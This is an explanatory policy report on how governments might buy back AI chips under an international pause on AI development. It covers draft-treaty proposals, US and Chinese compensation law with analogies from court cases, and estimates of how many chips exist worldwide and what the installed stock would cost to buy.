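# Government buybacks of AI chips, with lessons from nuclear and vehicle buybacks

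## What an AI chip buyback would be and who has proposed what

An AI chip buyback is a programme in which a government pays the owners of AI chips, the processors that train and run advanced AI models, to surrender them. The term comes from older programmes, chiefly for firearms and cars, and fits chips loosely because governments did not sell them originally. Writers on AI policy usually raise the subject when discussing an international agreement to pause or slow AI development. Such an agreement would limit future uses of chips. It would also have to settle what happens to the chips that companies, universities and states already own, and buying them is one option. Nobody seems to have worked out that option in detail. The closest proposals mostly call for monitoring chips in use or for destroying them, and those that call for destruction do not mention paying anyone.

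### The chips and who owns them

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is largely the multiplication of big tables of numbers. The main example is Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units), and another is Google's TPUs (tensor processing units). AI developers use these chips for training and inference. Training uses thousands of chips together, often for weeks, to set the internal numbers of a new model. Inference is running the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. Many chips can do both, but some are designed mainly for inference. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda on how governments might halt dangerous AI development, lists as an open question whether those chips could viably be used for training.

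A buyback could leave laptops and games consoles alone, because they are less powerful than AI chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence, published a draft treaty for doing so in November 2025. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft puts one H100, a widely used Nvidia data-centre GPU, at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. The blogger Scott Alexander prices the H100 at $40,000 in his Astral Codex Ten essay *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He adds that linking many small chips together works badly. He says the largest decentralised training run so far reached about 0.1 percent of the scale of a frontier model, and even that run used proper AI chips in separate places. In the full text of the draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature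 Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) concede that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so they rely on measuring how much computing a group of chips can do.

The unit for that measurement is the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one H100. Scher and colleagues set it at 989 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) per second at 16-bit precision. A FLOP is a single step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. They also express the unit as Total Processing Performance, which multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so an H100 rates 989 × 16 = 15,824. A chip with twice that rating counts as two H100-equivalents. The unit can be used to add up chips of different makes and years, though it leaves out memory, which also matters for training. It also doesn't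 reflect market value, so two owners with the same number of H100-equivalents may have paid, and may want back, very different sums.

Production of these chips is concentrated in a few firms. Nvidia designs the vast majority, and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips that go into them. Ownership is only slightly less concentrated. Scher and colleagues write that relatively few facilities house the vast majority of AI chips. The largest data centres have more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, while startups and universities have far fewer. According to MIRI, a well-funded university lab has about 16 H100-equivalents.

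The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, assumes that 87 percent of the world's AI computing capacity is in the United States in 2026 and 11 percent is in China, according to *Compute Forecast*, a projection of computing capacity up to 2031. That leaves about 2 percent for everyone else. Nobody has counted, and a chip's location doesn't show who owns it, because foreign companies can own or rent chips in American data centres. If the figures are even roughly right, programmes in two countries would reach almost the entire installed base, meaning all the AI chips that have been sold and still work.

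### Why a pause leaves a usable stock

A pause normally restricts training. The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban training any new model with more than 10^24 FLOP in total. It would require approval and monitoring for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, but not for smaller runs. Such a rule would leave every existing chip working, and most could still be used legally because companies could keep running their existing models.

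A government that decided to cheat could also use the same chips in a big data centre to break the rule quickly. Scher and colleagues calculate that a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in less than three hours, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and half of the hardware's theoretical speed. A cluster of 1,000 would need 12 days, one of 100 would need 117 days, and one of 16 would need about two years. The limit is low by current standards, since MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had already used more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025. But even a run that used a hundred times the limit would take the largest of these sites only about 12 days.

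Scher and colleagues argue that existing chips will still matter after factories have made many more new ones, because the danger depends on the number of chips outside monitoring and has little to do with their share of the world total. That seems right for a rule that a single violator can defeat.

It is harder to say how long the old chips would stay dangerous. Chips age, and the same authors estimate that their life cycle is typically a few years. Meanwhile, researchers keep finding ways to reach a given level of AI ability with less computation. The draft relies on an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, 1,000 surviving chips could do as much training after three years as 27,000 could today. A pause that also restricts research on algorithms, as MIRI's would, slows that progress, so ageing might reduce the old chips' usefulness faster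 than better algorithms increase it.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if the chips survive, there could be very little warning before a country built superintelligence. If the world decommissioned both its AI chips and the supply chain that makes them, that country might need a decade or more to assemble the infrastructure, giving others time to intervene. This is the strongest reason for wanting chips surrendered at all. But if a buyback covered only existing chips, factories would replace them unless the agreement also restricted production.

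### What counts as a buyback

In an AI chip buyback, a government pays owners in exchange for surrendering their chips. The government may then shred the chips, store them, or use them in a monitored data centre, as long as the former owners can no longer run them at will. A buyback can be voluntary or compulsory. In a voluntary buyback, owners will sell only if the offer reaches their reservation price, which is the lowest payment they would willingly accept for a chip.

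The table sets the voluntary form beside five other ways of dealing with the same chips.

| Arrangement | What the owner gets | Can the owner refuse? | What becomes of the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary buyback | A price the owner accepts | Yes | The government holds or destroys it |
| Compulsory purchase | A price under rules of law | No | The government holds, uses or destroys it |
| Seizure without payment | Nothing | No | The government holds or destroys it |
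| Monitored custody under private ownership | Continued use, perhaps a subsidy | Usually not | It runs permitted work under inspection |
| Trade-in | A replacement chip with built-in limits | Depends on the scheme | The old chip leaves use, the new one enters it |
| Mutual destruction by states | Whatever the owner's own state decides | Depends on that state | Each state destroys it |

A compulsory purchase is a buyback if the government wants to retire the chips or bring them under control, but not if it simply wants chips. For example, the US government could use the Defense Production Act of 1950, a statute for securing supplies of strategic resources, to acquire GPUs for a public computing cloud. The government would pay owners for their chips, but the amount of computing in the world would stay the same.

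MIRI's draft includes seizure without payment only as a response to cheating. Under Article XI, as MIRI summarizes it, the governing council may require AI hardware to be given up after a confirmed violation. Taking chips without payment from owners who have broken no rule would raise problems under compensation law, at least in the United States.

Under custody, the owner keeps title to the chips and most of their use, but public money may still be involved. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests tax incentives or infrastructure support for owners of small numbers of chips, such as academic institutions and startups, if they move those chips into large data centres. This would pay owners to move their chips without surrendering them, so it falls outside the definition of a buyback, although the difference might matter little for a government's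 budget.

A trade-in would replace old chips with new ones whose hardware can limit or report what they do. These mechanisms would have to withstand a capable state trying to break them, and nobody can yet supply chips that secure. Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated in 2024 that ideal versions would take two to five years to develop, with less secure ones possible within months. Scher and colleagues, writing more than a year later, knew of no significant progress and kept the same estimate. They are more hopeful about retrofitting old chips, which they think might take one to two years if authorities already know where the chips are. A successful retrofit would make most trade-ins unnecessary, because owners could keep their old chips.

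The definition is hardest to apply to a company that still owns its chips but takes money to leave them switched off. Article VII of MIRI's draft already requires operators to power off hardware when inspectors cannot be confident that it is doing only permitted work. Inspectors or other approved means must then continually confirm that it stays off. Scher and colleagues mention no payment for this, but a government could add a yearly sum for each idle chip.

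Whether paying a company to switch off its chips counts as a buyback depends on whether the company could use them again, rather than on who owns them. If engineers permanently disabled the chips and the company kept them, the company would still own them, but the government would have achieved everything a buyback is meant to achieve. If the chips were only switched off, the company could use them again as soon as the payments stopped or the agreement collapsed. A paid switch-off is therefore better classed as a form of paid custody. It leaves the breakout problem unchanged, and inspectors would have to stay for as long as the arrangement lasted.

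For a six-month pause, paying owners to keep their chips idle would probably be much cheaper than buying the chips. It would not be much cheaper over the decades that Scher and colleagues have in mind. Chips lose most of their value within a few years, so a fee that fully compensated the owner over decades would add up to nearly the chip's price. By then the hardware would be obsolete, and the company would have little reason to switch it on.

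### The nearest published proposals

As of October 2026, no government, company or research group appears to have published a plan for buying AI chips to take them out of use that sets out prices, a budget and a procedure. Work on chip control has mostly covered how to find and monitor chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), for example, surveys technical means for verifying and enforcing AI agreements and leaves legal and commercial frictions outside its scope. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* does ask what "carrots and sticks" might persuade owners and countries to centralise their chips. Its examples include tax breaks, lighter regulation, sanctions and compulsion under the Defense Production Act, but not outright purchase.

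MIRI's draft comes closest to proposing a buyback, in an appendix, but its main text would have countries move their chips into monitored facilities. Article V applies to what Scher and colleagues call a covered chip cluster, which is any set of AI chips that sit together, or work together over fast connections, and have more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s. Three standard eight-chip H100 servers in one building would qualify. Each country that joins would have 120 days to locate all such clusters on its territory, move them into facilities it has declared to an international technical body, and give that body a register of them, which the country must then update at least every 90 days. Nobody could split up a cluster to avoid the threshold. Any transfer of chips would need 14 days' notice and the body's approval. Broken chips would count as working until the body certified their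 destruction, so that nobody could write them off and repair them later.

Scher and colleagues chose the threshold of 16 H100s as a compromise, low enough that an unmonitored cluster would need about two years to reach the training limit and high enough to spare hobbyists. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues also doubt that authorities could find much smaller groups of chips.

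None of this requires government ownership. A large data centre may stay in place and in private hands if it accepts monitoring. The owner of a small cluster may have to send the chips to a bigger site and use them remotely, which Scher and colleagues do not consider very burdensome because cloud computing customers already work that way. In a single sentence on the United States, they note that centralisation might be done under the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, which lets the government take private property for public purposes if it pays compensation.

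The appendix, on locating and consolidating chips, briefly outlines three options under the heading "Storage and Compensation Programs". Governments could buy chips outright and place them in monitored facilities, or owners could keep control of their chips but house them in such facilities, with inducements such as subsidised electricity. Governments might also buy broken chips at a reduced price, to certify their destruction and prevent anyone from repairing them for use elsewhere. Scher and colleagues think that programmes like these could account for a large fraction of a country's consolidation effort, but they give no prices or cost estimate.

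For the domestic round-up, the paper rates compensation as very useful for clusters of about 16 to 100 H100-equivalents and somewhat useful for those around 1,000. It gives compensation no mark for sites of 10,000 or more. Authorities can find those sites by their size and power use, and would monitor their operators whether or not anyone paid them. Payment in this scheme is meant to bring forward small owners, who hold a minor part of the world's capacity. A buyback meant to shrink that capacity would have to target the large sites, where the paper treats payment as unnecessary.

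The draft's timetable is also least clear for small owners. Article V allows 120 days for every covered cluster, while the staged plan in the appendix allows about two years for those between 16 and 100. Scher and colleagues reject purely voluntary submission of chips for monitoring, because some owners will refuse and because China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding some. They discuss compensation as a supplement to mandatory reporting, inspections and searches of sales records.

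Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a blunter approach, in which the United States and China would each destroy a fraction of their chips at some agreed level of AI capability. He argues that it is easy to verify that a chip has been destroyed, but hard to verify that a working chip is not helping to advance AI. He grants that a comprehensive deal, carried out well, would probably be better, since it would leave computing power for safety research and ordinary business. His version also requires each side to know roughly how many chips the other has, which he thinks intelligence agencies could probably estimate to within 5 percent. One respondent pointed out that errors matter more as the cut gets deeper. If a country means to eliminate 90 percent of its rival's chips but overlooks 5 percent, the rival keeps 15 percent instead of 10, which is half again as many as intended.

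Another objection arose after a reader compared the idea to the START treaties on nuclear weapons. A critic replied that warheads beyond what deterrence requires contribute nothing to an economy unless someone turns their uranium into reactor fuel, while even very old GPUs can do useful civilian work that would be lost permanently if they were destroyed. The critic is right that this is a real loss, but it hardly weakens the proposal, because Greenblatt had already conceded the point about economic use. It matters more for the question of payment, since owners would want compensation for roughly the work their chips could still do, and Greenblatt does not discuss who should bear that loss. American AI chips belong largely to private companies, so a president who had promised Beijing to destroy a third of them would first have to acquire them. A voluntary or compulsory buyback would be an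 obvious way to do that.

The most recent of the large proposals, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends but does not predict a "Plan A" under which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence to 2040. According to Scott Alexander at Astral Codex Ten, chip factories, chip buyers and the data centres that host the chips would all have to register with the government and submit to inspections. Owners would need permission to resell their chips. Data centres would have to be very secure against cyber-attack, and their chips would eventually carry cryptographic software that let either Washington or Beijing halt their work. Cruder kill switches would be used until that software was ready. Alexander guesses that the rules would raise the price of AI chips by a few percent. Owners would keep their chips and go on using them, so this is another custody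 proposal, on a very large scale.

Plan A does offer middle powers an inducement to join its regime, in the form of a share of computing power. According to Astral Codex Ten's account of the forecast, by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter as much compute as the leading laboratory. Governments would be handing out compute to win cooperation, whereas in a buyback they would spend money to take it away from owners. Handing it out makes sense if AI is meant to advance slowly under supervision, but would make little sense for a full halt.

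Such a plan depends heavily on the agreement holding. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that the plan's authors individually give Plan A a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, and that their own analysis puts the chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years at roughly 48 percent. If it collapsed, the registered chips would still exist, in greater numbers than today. One contributor to the scenario, commenting on the announcement by AI Futures Project, prefers a variant called "Plan A*", in which governments build far fewer data centres and heavily restrict the supply of compute to slow progress. The commenter thinks this alone might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. It would keep new chips from accumulating, but the commenter does not say what to do with those already in use.

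## What a government would owe owners by law

If the U.S. government consolidated the country's AI chips under the Takings Clause, as Scher and colleagues suggest, it would owe owners "just compensation" for whatever it took. An owner who has to hand over chips has a strong claim to their market value. An owner who keeps the chips but may not train models on them has a much weaker claim, and one who loses only the right to sell them has hardly any. The amount owed is harder to determine, because a pause would itself destroy much of the value that the government might have to pay for.

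### Taking the chips

The leading authority on movable goods is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). A federal programme for supporting prices required raisin growers to give the government part of their crop. The Horne family refused, and the government fined them the market value of the raisins plus a penalty. A lower court ruled against the family, partly because it thought personal property had less protection than land. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the government must pay for movable goods it takes, just as it pays for land. The government had also argued that growers accepted the programme by choosing to sell raisins. According to Justia's summary of the ruling, *Horne v. Dep't of Agriculture* (2015), the Court answered that selling produce is not a benefit the government may withhold until growers give up a constitutional right. That reasoning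 would make it hard for the government to avoid paying for chips by requiring data centres to agree, as a condition of their licences, to surrender them for free.

A federal order to deliver AI chips to a government warehouse would almost certainly be a taking under *Horne*. An order that owners destroy their own chips is less clearly a taking, because the government would receive nothing. The same question arose with bump stocks, which let a semi-automatic rifle fire almost like a machine gun. A 2018 federal rule gave owners 90 days to destroy them or hand them in. When owners sued, the government argued that it had not seized anything. In *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States*, Smith (2025) rejected that defence for the US Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the federal government. He wrote that a legal demand backed by penalties was enough, as it had been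 for the raisins in *Horne*. His ruling let the claim go forward but awarded no money.

Companies may also have chips on order. In *Brooks-Scanlon Corp. v. United States* (1924), the government requisitioned a ship still under construction and took over the buyer's contract, which fixed a price far below the market. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the contract was itself property and that the government owed the buyer its value on the day of the taking, not just a refund of progress payments. A cloud company with a low contract price and an early place in Nvidia's order queue could make the same argument.

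### Pausing their use

A pause that bans training but leaves chips with their owners is a restriction on use, and US courts are more lenient about those. They usually apply a test from *Penn Central* (1978), a case about building above a New York railway station. A judge weighs the economic impact on the owner, how far the rule upsets the expectations behind the owner's investment, and the character of the government's action. Under an exception from *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the government must automatically pay the owner if a rule eliminates all economically beneficial use of land.

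The main case on temporary bans is *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002). A planning agency had stopped most building around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it prepared a land-use plan, and landowners asked the Supreme Court to treat any such freeze as an automatic taking. The Court refused and said that courts should apply the *Penn Central* test instead, although it suggested that they should be especially sceptical of freezes longer than a year. Under this ruling, a government could probably ban large training runs for some months without paying chip owners.

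The analogy weakens as the pause gets longer. Part of the Court's reasoning in *Tahoe-Sierra* was that land recovers its value once a ban ends. Chips have a useful life of only a few years, so an owner who waits out a five-year ban is left with obsolete hardware. Owners could fairly describe a long pause as a permanent ban on the chips they have now. Smith drew a similar distinction in June 2026 when he ruled on a bump-stock maker's patents. In a passage quoted in *CFC govt ordering destruction of bump stocks could be a physical taking* (2026), a post on a property-law blog, he noted that the government had meant to end the patent rights, not pause them while it decided what to do.

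The government's best defense of a ban on training alone is that most owners could still earn money by running existing models. A large fall in value doesn't guarantee compensation either. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), the Supreme Court let Los Angeles shut down a brickyard without payment, although the owner said this cut his land's value from $800,000 to about $60,000. The government could therefore probably ban training without paying owners, even if the ban hurt them badly. Ordering owners to switch their chips off for several years would be much riskier for the government.

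Owners could also seek compensation for monitoring. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors will at first need ongoing physical access to the chips. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken property by letting union organisers onto farms for a few hours a day. The Court made an exception for health and safety inspections that come with a licence or permit, which should cover ordinary visits to a licensed data centre. It is less clear that the exception covers inspectors from a rival government who stay for decades.

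### Banning possession or sale

A government would owe owners least if it banned only the sale of chips. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), dealers in Native American artefacts challenged rules against selling objects that contained eagle feathers, including objects made before the rules existed. The Supreme Court held that losing this one right among many was not a taking, because the dealers could still keep the objects, give them away or charge people to see them. The government could probably require permission for chip resales on the same basis. *Allard* would be a poor guide if the government banned both use and sale, because the artefacts kept most of their value to their owners, while a GPU that can't be used or sold would have almost none.

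A ban on possession is closer to physical surrender. The bump-stock cases are the most relevant here, though they do not settle the matter. In *McCutchen v. United States* (2021), the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the Court of Federal Claims, rejected the owners' claim. Congress had banned most private possession of machine guns in 1986, before any of these bump stocks existed, and the owners accepted for the purposes of their case that the 2018 rule was a valid reading of that ban. The judges concluded that the owners had never had a right to keep the devices if such a rule was issued, so the government had taken nothing from them.

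In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *Garland v. Cargill* that bump stocks are not machine guns, which removed the basis for that decision. The lawsuit was reopened, and more claims have followed. In June 2026, the ruling in *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States* (Smith, 2026) let the manufacturer Slide Fire seek compensation for more than 85,000 destroyed bump stocks. Slide Fire values them at $350 to $1,200 each, or roughly $30 million to $102 million in total. It may also seek payment for the patents that the rule made useless. A chip designer could try the same claim if an agreement banned its products outright, though MIRI's draft would allow monitored production to continue.

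*McCutchen* would not help a government that wanted the chips already in American data centres, because no earlier statute made it illegal to own them. It might help with chips bought later. If Congress banned unregistered clusters above a certain size today, anyone who bought chips afterwards would own them subject to that ban, and within a few years most of the stock would be chips bought under it. But the Federal Circuit relied on a very specific prohibition, so a vague warning that the government might one day want the chips back would probably not be enough. *Horne* would also be an obstacle to a law that just declared that owners must surrender chips in future without compensation.

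### Whether a dangerous good earns compensation

Governments have long used the police power, their general authority to protect health and safety, to destroy diseased animals, contraband and other hazards without paying the owners. A government could argue that advanced AI chips are also hazards, and that if an uncontrolled cluster might help cause a catastrophe, its owner has no more right to payment than the owner of a building about to collapse.

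Several judges have accepted this kind of argument. The Court of Federal Claims used it in 2019 to dismiss the bump-stock claims. The Federal Circuit upheld the dismissal for a different reason, given in *McCutchen*, but Judge Wallach wrote separately that the police-power reasoning was right (Fed Circuit Blog, 2021). A federal district court has also held that a state's bump-stock ban was not a taking.

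The majority in *McCutchen* left the question open but saw a serious problem with a police-power exception. The Supreme Court has said that the "public use" for which a government may take property extends as far as the police power. If acting under the police power excused the government from paying, it would be hard to see which takings still required payment. The exception would have to cover only part of the police power, and the judges did not think anyone had explained which part.

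Chips pose a further difficulty because their danger comes mostly from how people use them and how many they connect. The same hardware can serve a hospital or train a prohibited model. MIRI's draft would keep most chips running under inspection, which is hard to reconcile with calling them inherently noxious. The companies also bought the chips openly, in a market that the government encouraged.

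Congress has been cautious even with goods that are much more obviously dangerous than AI chips. When it banned machine guns in 1986, it let owners keep those they already possessed lawfully. Smith says it did so partly to avoid paying a large amount of compensation. His evidence is indirect, mainly a general finding in the same act about protecting citizens from uncompensated takings. The exemption did, however, limit the government's liability.

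The government withdrew its police-power defence in the revived bump-stock case in 2025, but it could raise the defence again if Congress passed a law against AI chips. The police power belongs to the legislature, and the 2018 bump-stock rule was an agency's unlawful reading of a statute. The defence might succeed against someone who hid a cluster after the deadline for declaring it. A budget for buying chips from companies that had obeyed the law should not depend on it.

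### Market value and its date

The usual measure of just compensation is fair market value, what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller in cash. Justice Roberts, writing for the Supreme Court in *United States v. Miller* (1943), explained that the aim is to leave the owner as well off financially as if the government had not taken the property. Courts value the property as of the date of the taking. Roberts admitted that when there have been few recent sales, the valuation is at best "a guess by informed persons", and sales of used AI chips could easily be that scarce after a pause.

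Under *Miller*, market value excludes any special value that property has because it suits its owner's particular needs. An AI company that would not willingly sell a chip for less than $60,000 would receive $30,000 if that was the market price. It would usually get nothing for lost customers or for a product it never launched. It might have a stronger claim for damage to the property it keeps. If the government takes part of a property that the owner uses as a single unit, compensation includes the loss in value of the rest. Courts developed that rule for land, but the owner of a purpose-built data centre could argue that the building, cooling and power supply lose most of their value without the chips.

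*Miller* itself concerned changes in value that the government had caused. Congress had authorised a California water project that required moving a railway. Land near the likely new route had been mostly uncleared brush, but speculators bought it and a settlement called Boomtown grew there. When the government took a strip for the railway in December 1938, the owners wanted to be paid what it was worth on that date. The government had definitely committed itself to the project in August 1937, and the trial judge told the jury to ignore any later increase in value that came from the project's authorisation. The Supreme Court agreed with the owners about the date but upheld the judge's instruction, because their land had probably been within the project since the government committed itself. Counting the increase would have let the owners profit by guessing what the government would have to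 pay.

In *United States v. Cors* (1949), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same idea to movable property in wartime. Cors had bought a worn-out steam tug from the Coast Guard for $2,875 in March 1942 and spent about $5,700 on repairs. The government requisitioned it that October and offered $9,000. The Court of Claims found the tug was worth $15,500, of which $5,000 came from wartime harbour traffic and the government's own need for vessels. The Supreme Court held that the government need not pay the part that came from its own demand, which the Court called "hold-up value". But Cors was entitled to the value his repairs had added, and to any rise from general increases in prices or earnings. The lower court had not separated these causes, so the justices sent the case back.

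### A chip that falls from $30,000 to $5,000

Suppose an AI chip sells for $30,000. The government announces a pause on training, and the price drops to $5,000 because few customers need so much computing power just to run existing models. The government then orders owners to sell. It could offer $5,000, the market price on the date of the taking, but owners will want $30,000.

*Miller* and *Cors* both dealt with price increases, but their logic also covers decreases. The government should not profit by announcing plans that drive the price down if an owner may not profit from plans that drive it up. In *United States v. Virginia Electric & Power Co.* (1961), a dam project had destroyed a power company's right to flood some farmland. Justice Stewart wrote for the Supreme Court that the valuation should give no weight to the prospect of the taking, and he expressly ruled out counting depreciation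 caused by that prospect once the government had committed itself. The Court restated the rule in *United States v. Reynolds* (1970) and treated it as applying to both increases and decreases.

That favours the owner, but only if the lost $25,000 came from the project for which the government is taking the chip. A government lawyer would argue that the pause and the purchase are separate. If the pause is a lawful restriction that requires no compensation, then at the time of the purchase the owner has a chip that nobody may use for large training runs, and it is worth $5,000. *Virginia Electric* gives this argument some support too. The Court refused compensation for the land's value as a hydroelectric site, because that value came from a river over which the government already had overriding rights. It might likewise refuse compensation for a use of chips that the government could ban without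 paying. The comparison is strained, though, because the government's special rights over navigable rivers are old and specific, and it has no such rights over computation.

The decision would probably depend on whether the pause and the purchase were one project from the start. The table gives the likely result for five sequences of events, using invented prices.

| Sequence | Likely compensation | Reason |
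|---|---|---|
| One law imposes the pause and the purchase, and the government takes the chip at once | $30,000 | The project caused the whole fall |
| The same law, but the government takes the chip a year later, when it would have been worth $22,000 anyway | $22,000 | The owner bears ordinary ageing |
| Congress enacts only a pause, then decides three years later to buy the chips | $5,000 or less | The fall came from an earlier, separate policy |
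| Months of talks cut the price to $18,000 before Congress commits itself to both measures | Perhaps $18,000 | *Miller* starts the clock at commitment |
| One law also stops production, and scarcity lifts the price to $45,000 | $30,000 | The project caused the rise |

MIRI's draft combines a cap on training with a duty to consolidate chips within 120 days, so it would fit the first row if Congress adopted it as a package and bought the chips immediately. A government that wanted to pay less would have an incentive to adopt the two measures separately. Judges might still treat them as one if officials had planned the purchase all along, and internal documents showing that plan could then raise the owners' compensation by $25,000 a chip.

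An international agreement makes it harder to identify what caused the chips' value to fall. Part of the fall might come from China's restrictions on Chinese buyers, or from investors losing confidence in AI for other reasons, and a court could decline to compensate the owner for that part. The court would then have to separate the causes for millions of chips, which the Court of Claims had failed to do for one tug.

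If the government destroyed a third of each company's chips, the remaining two thirds might become more valuable, but the government would be unwise to count on deducting that gain from its payment. *Miller* allows the government to deduct such a gain when it takes part of a single piece of land. In *Horne*, three justices would have sent the case back to consider whether higher raisin prices had already compensated the family, but the majority measured compensation by the market value that the government had set for its fine.

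Congress can pay more than the Constitution requires, and it could avoid much of this litigation by using a price list from before the announcement. Owners could still sue if the listed prices were too low.

### Which statutes could authorise a purchase

The Takings Clause requires payment but does not give a president authority to acquire chips. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court blocked President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills because Congress had not authorised it. For a voluntary buyback, Congress would mainly have to provide the money and name an agency to spend it. A compulsory buyback would need a statute allowing the government to take the chips.

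As passed in 1950, the Defense Production Act let the president requisition equipment and materials needed for national defence in return for just compensation, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. The surviving parts let the government put its own orders ahead of other customers', allocate materials and spend money to expand supply. The government could use these powers to get new chips from Nvidia, as in the public computing cloud mentioned earlier. A president might argue that the power to allocate "facilities" also covers existing data centres, but that would be a bold reading because it would restore the requisition power that Congress let expire.

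Other laws cover only some of the chips. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president freeze foreign-owned property in an emergency, but it allows confiscation only in narrow circumstances involving armed hostilities or an attack on the United States. Federal condemnation statutes let agencies acquire land, including the land under a data centre, but it is doubtful that agencies could use them to acquire the chips inside, which owners can unplug and remove.

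Congress would therefore probably need a new law, and the Merchant Marine Act of 1936 is a useful model. Section 902, which the government used to take the tug in *Cors*, allowed it to requisition American-owned vessels in a declared emergency. The government had to pay just compensation, but not for any increase in value due to the causes that made the taking necessary. An owner who disputed the offer could accept 75 percent and sue for the rest. A 1931 law on land is even faster. The government receives title as soon as it files a declaration and deposits its estimate of compensation with a court, and the owner can then draw the money. Three of the owners in *Miller* later had to return some of it because the jury valued their land below the government's estimate.

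Acting without a proper statute would not necessarily save the government money. In *Darby Development Co. v. United States* (2024), the Federal Circuit broadened the range of unlawful official actions for which owners can demand compensation, and in 2025 it declined to reconsider the decision. In the bump-stock litigation, Smith let Slide Fire seek repayment of what it had spent destroying its inventory under the invalid rule, because every dollar it spent had saved the government a dollar. If a president ordered companies to shred their chips under a doubtful reading of an old law, the government could end up owing them for both the chips and the shredding.

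### China and foreign owners

China's constitution allows the state to expropriate or requisition private property in the public interest, according to law and with compensation. Article 117 of the country's Civil Code, in force since 2021, requires "fair and reasonable" compensation and covers movable property as well as land. Article 245 allows temporary requisition in emergencies such as disasters and epidemics. Because the state must return the property after use and compensate the owner for the requisition, including any damage or loss, Article 245 would suit temporary custody of chips better than their destruction.

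These provisions do not mention fair market value or a valuation date, so they don't settle whether a Chinese owner would receive the equivalent of $30,000 or $5,000. A special law or an administrative decision could fix the price. If the owner is a state company, the government could move the chips within the state sector and treat any payment as bookkeeping. Private companies would have more to lose. The Chinese government could probably carry out its side of an agreement faster and more cheaply than the US government could. That difference might make American companies less willing to accept a low offer.

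The Takings Clause also protects foreign companies that own chips in the United States. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Russian Volunteer Fleet v. United States* (1931), after the government had requisitioned a Russian company's contracts for ships under construction. China's Foreign Investment Law promises timely, fair and reasonable compensation if the state expropriates a foreign investment.

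Investment treaties may give such owners a second route, often through international arbitration. A typical treaty allows expropriation only for a public purpose, without discrimination and with prompt payment of fair market value. The 2012 US model treaty uses the value immediately before the expropriation and excludes any change that occurred because the plan had become known earlier. For a purchase announced in advance, that points to the $30,000 price. Under an annex, however, non-discriminatory rules to protect public health, safety or the environment only rarely count as indirect expropriation, so the investor might still get nothing for a ban on training alone. Not all countries have investment treaties with each other. The United States and China do not, so the main written protection for American-owned chips in China is Chinese law.

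## What the installed base would cost to buy

The AI chips delivered worldwide by the end of 2025 cost their owners about $340 billion, not counting servers or buildings. Their market value in a forced sale at that date would probably have been between $240 billion and $380 billion, depending mostly on how long chips stay useful and what they can earn. As the stock grew, the total its owners had paid probably rose to at least $560 billion by October 2026. Nobody seems to publish such totals, so the estimates have to start from how many chips the makers have sold, when, and at what price.

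### How many chips there are

The most detailed public counts come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Chipmakers rarely disclose unit sales, so Epoch estimates them. For Nvidia and AMD, it splits reported revenue among chip models using the companies' comments to investors, then divides by an average price. For Google's TPUs, it starts with the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them. For Amazon's Trainium2 chips, it relies mainly on Amazon's statement in February 2026 that 1.4 million had "landed". For Huawei, it combines outside analysts' estimates.

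The table shows the most important models. The Nvidia and Google counts run to about the start of November 2025, AMD's to September and the others to the end of the year.

| Chip | Units | Price each | H100-equivalents per chip | Price per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 0.9 million | $12,000 | 0.32 | $38,000 |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 4.3 million | $25,000 | 1 | $25,000 |
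| Nvidia H20, made for China | 1.5 million | $12,000 | 0.15 | $80,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 1.6 million | $37,000 | 2.53 | $15,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | 0.9 million | $43,000 | 2.53 | $17,000 |
| Google TPU v6e | 2.3 million | $4,100 | 0.93 | $4,400 |
| Google TPU v7 | 0.1 million | $11,700 | 2.33 | $5,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 1.4 million | $4,000 | 0.67 | $5,900 |
| AMD MI300X | 0.5 million | $12,500 | 1.32 | $9,500 |
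| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.7 million | $20,000 | 0.77 | $26,000 |

Epoch compares chips by their speed at 8-bit arithmetic and MIRI's draft treaty uses 16-bit, but the ratios are the same for most chips.

Together, the chip models add up to about 17.3 million H100-equivalents, but that leaves out most of the last quarter of 2025, the biggest yet. According to Voronoi's data graphic *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in that quarter and Google 976,000. Adding the missing shipments brings the total to about 20.5 million. By coincidence, the number of physical chips is also around 20 million.

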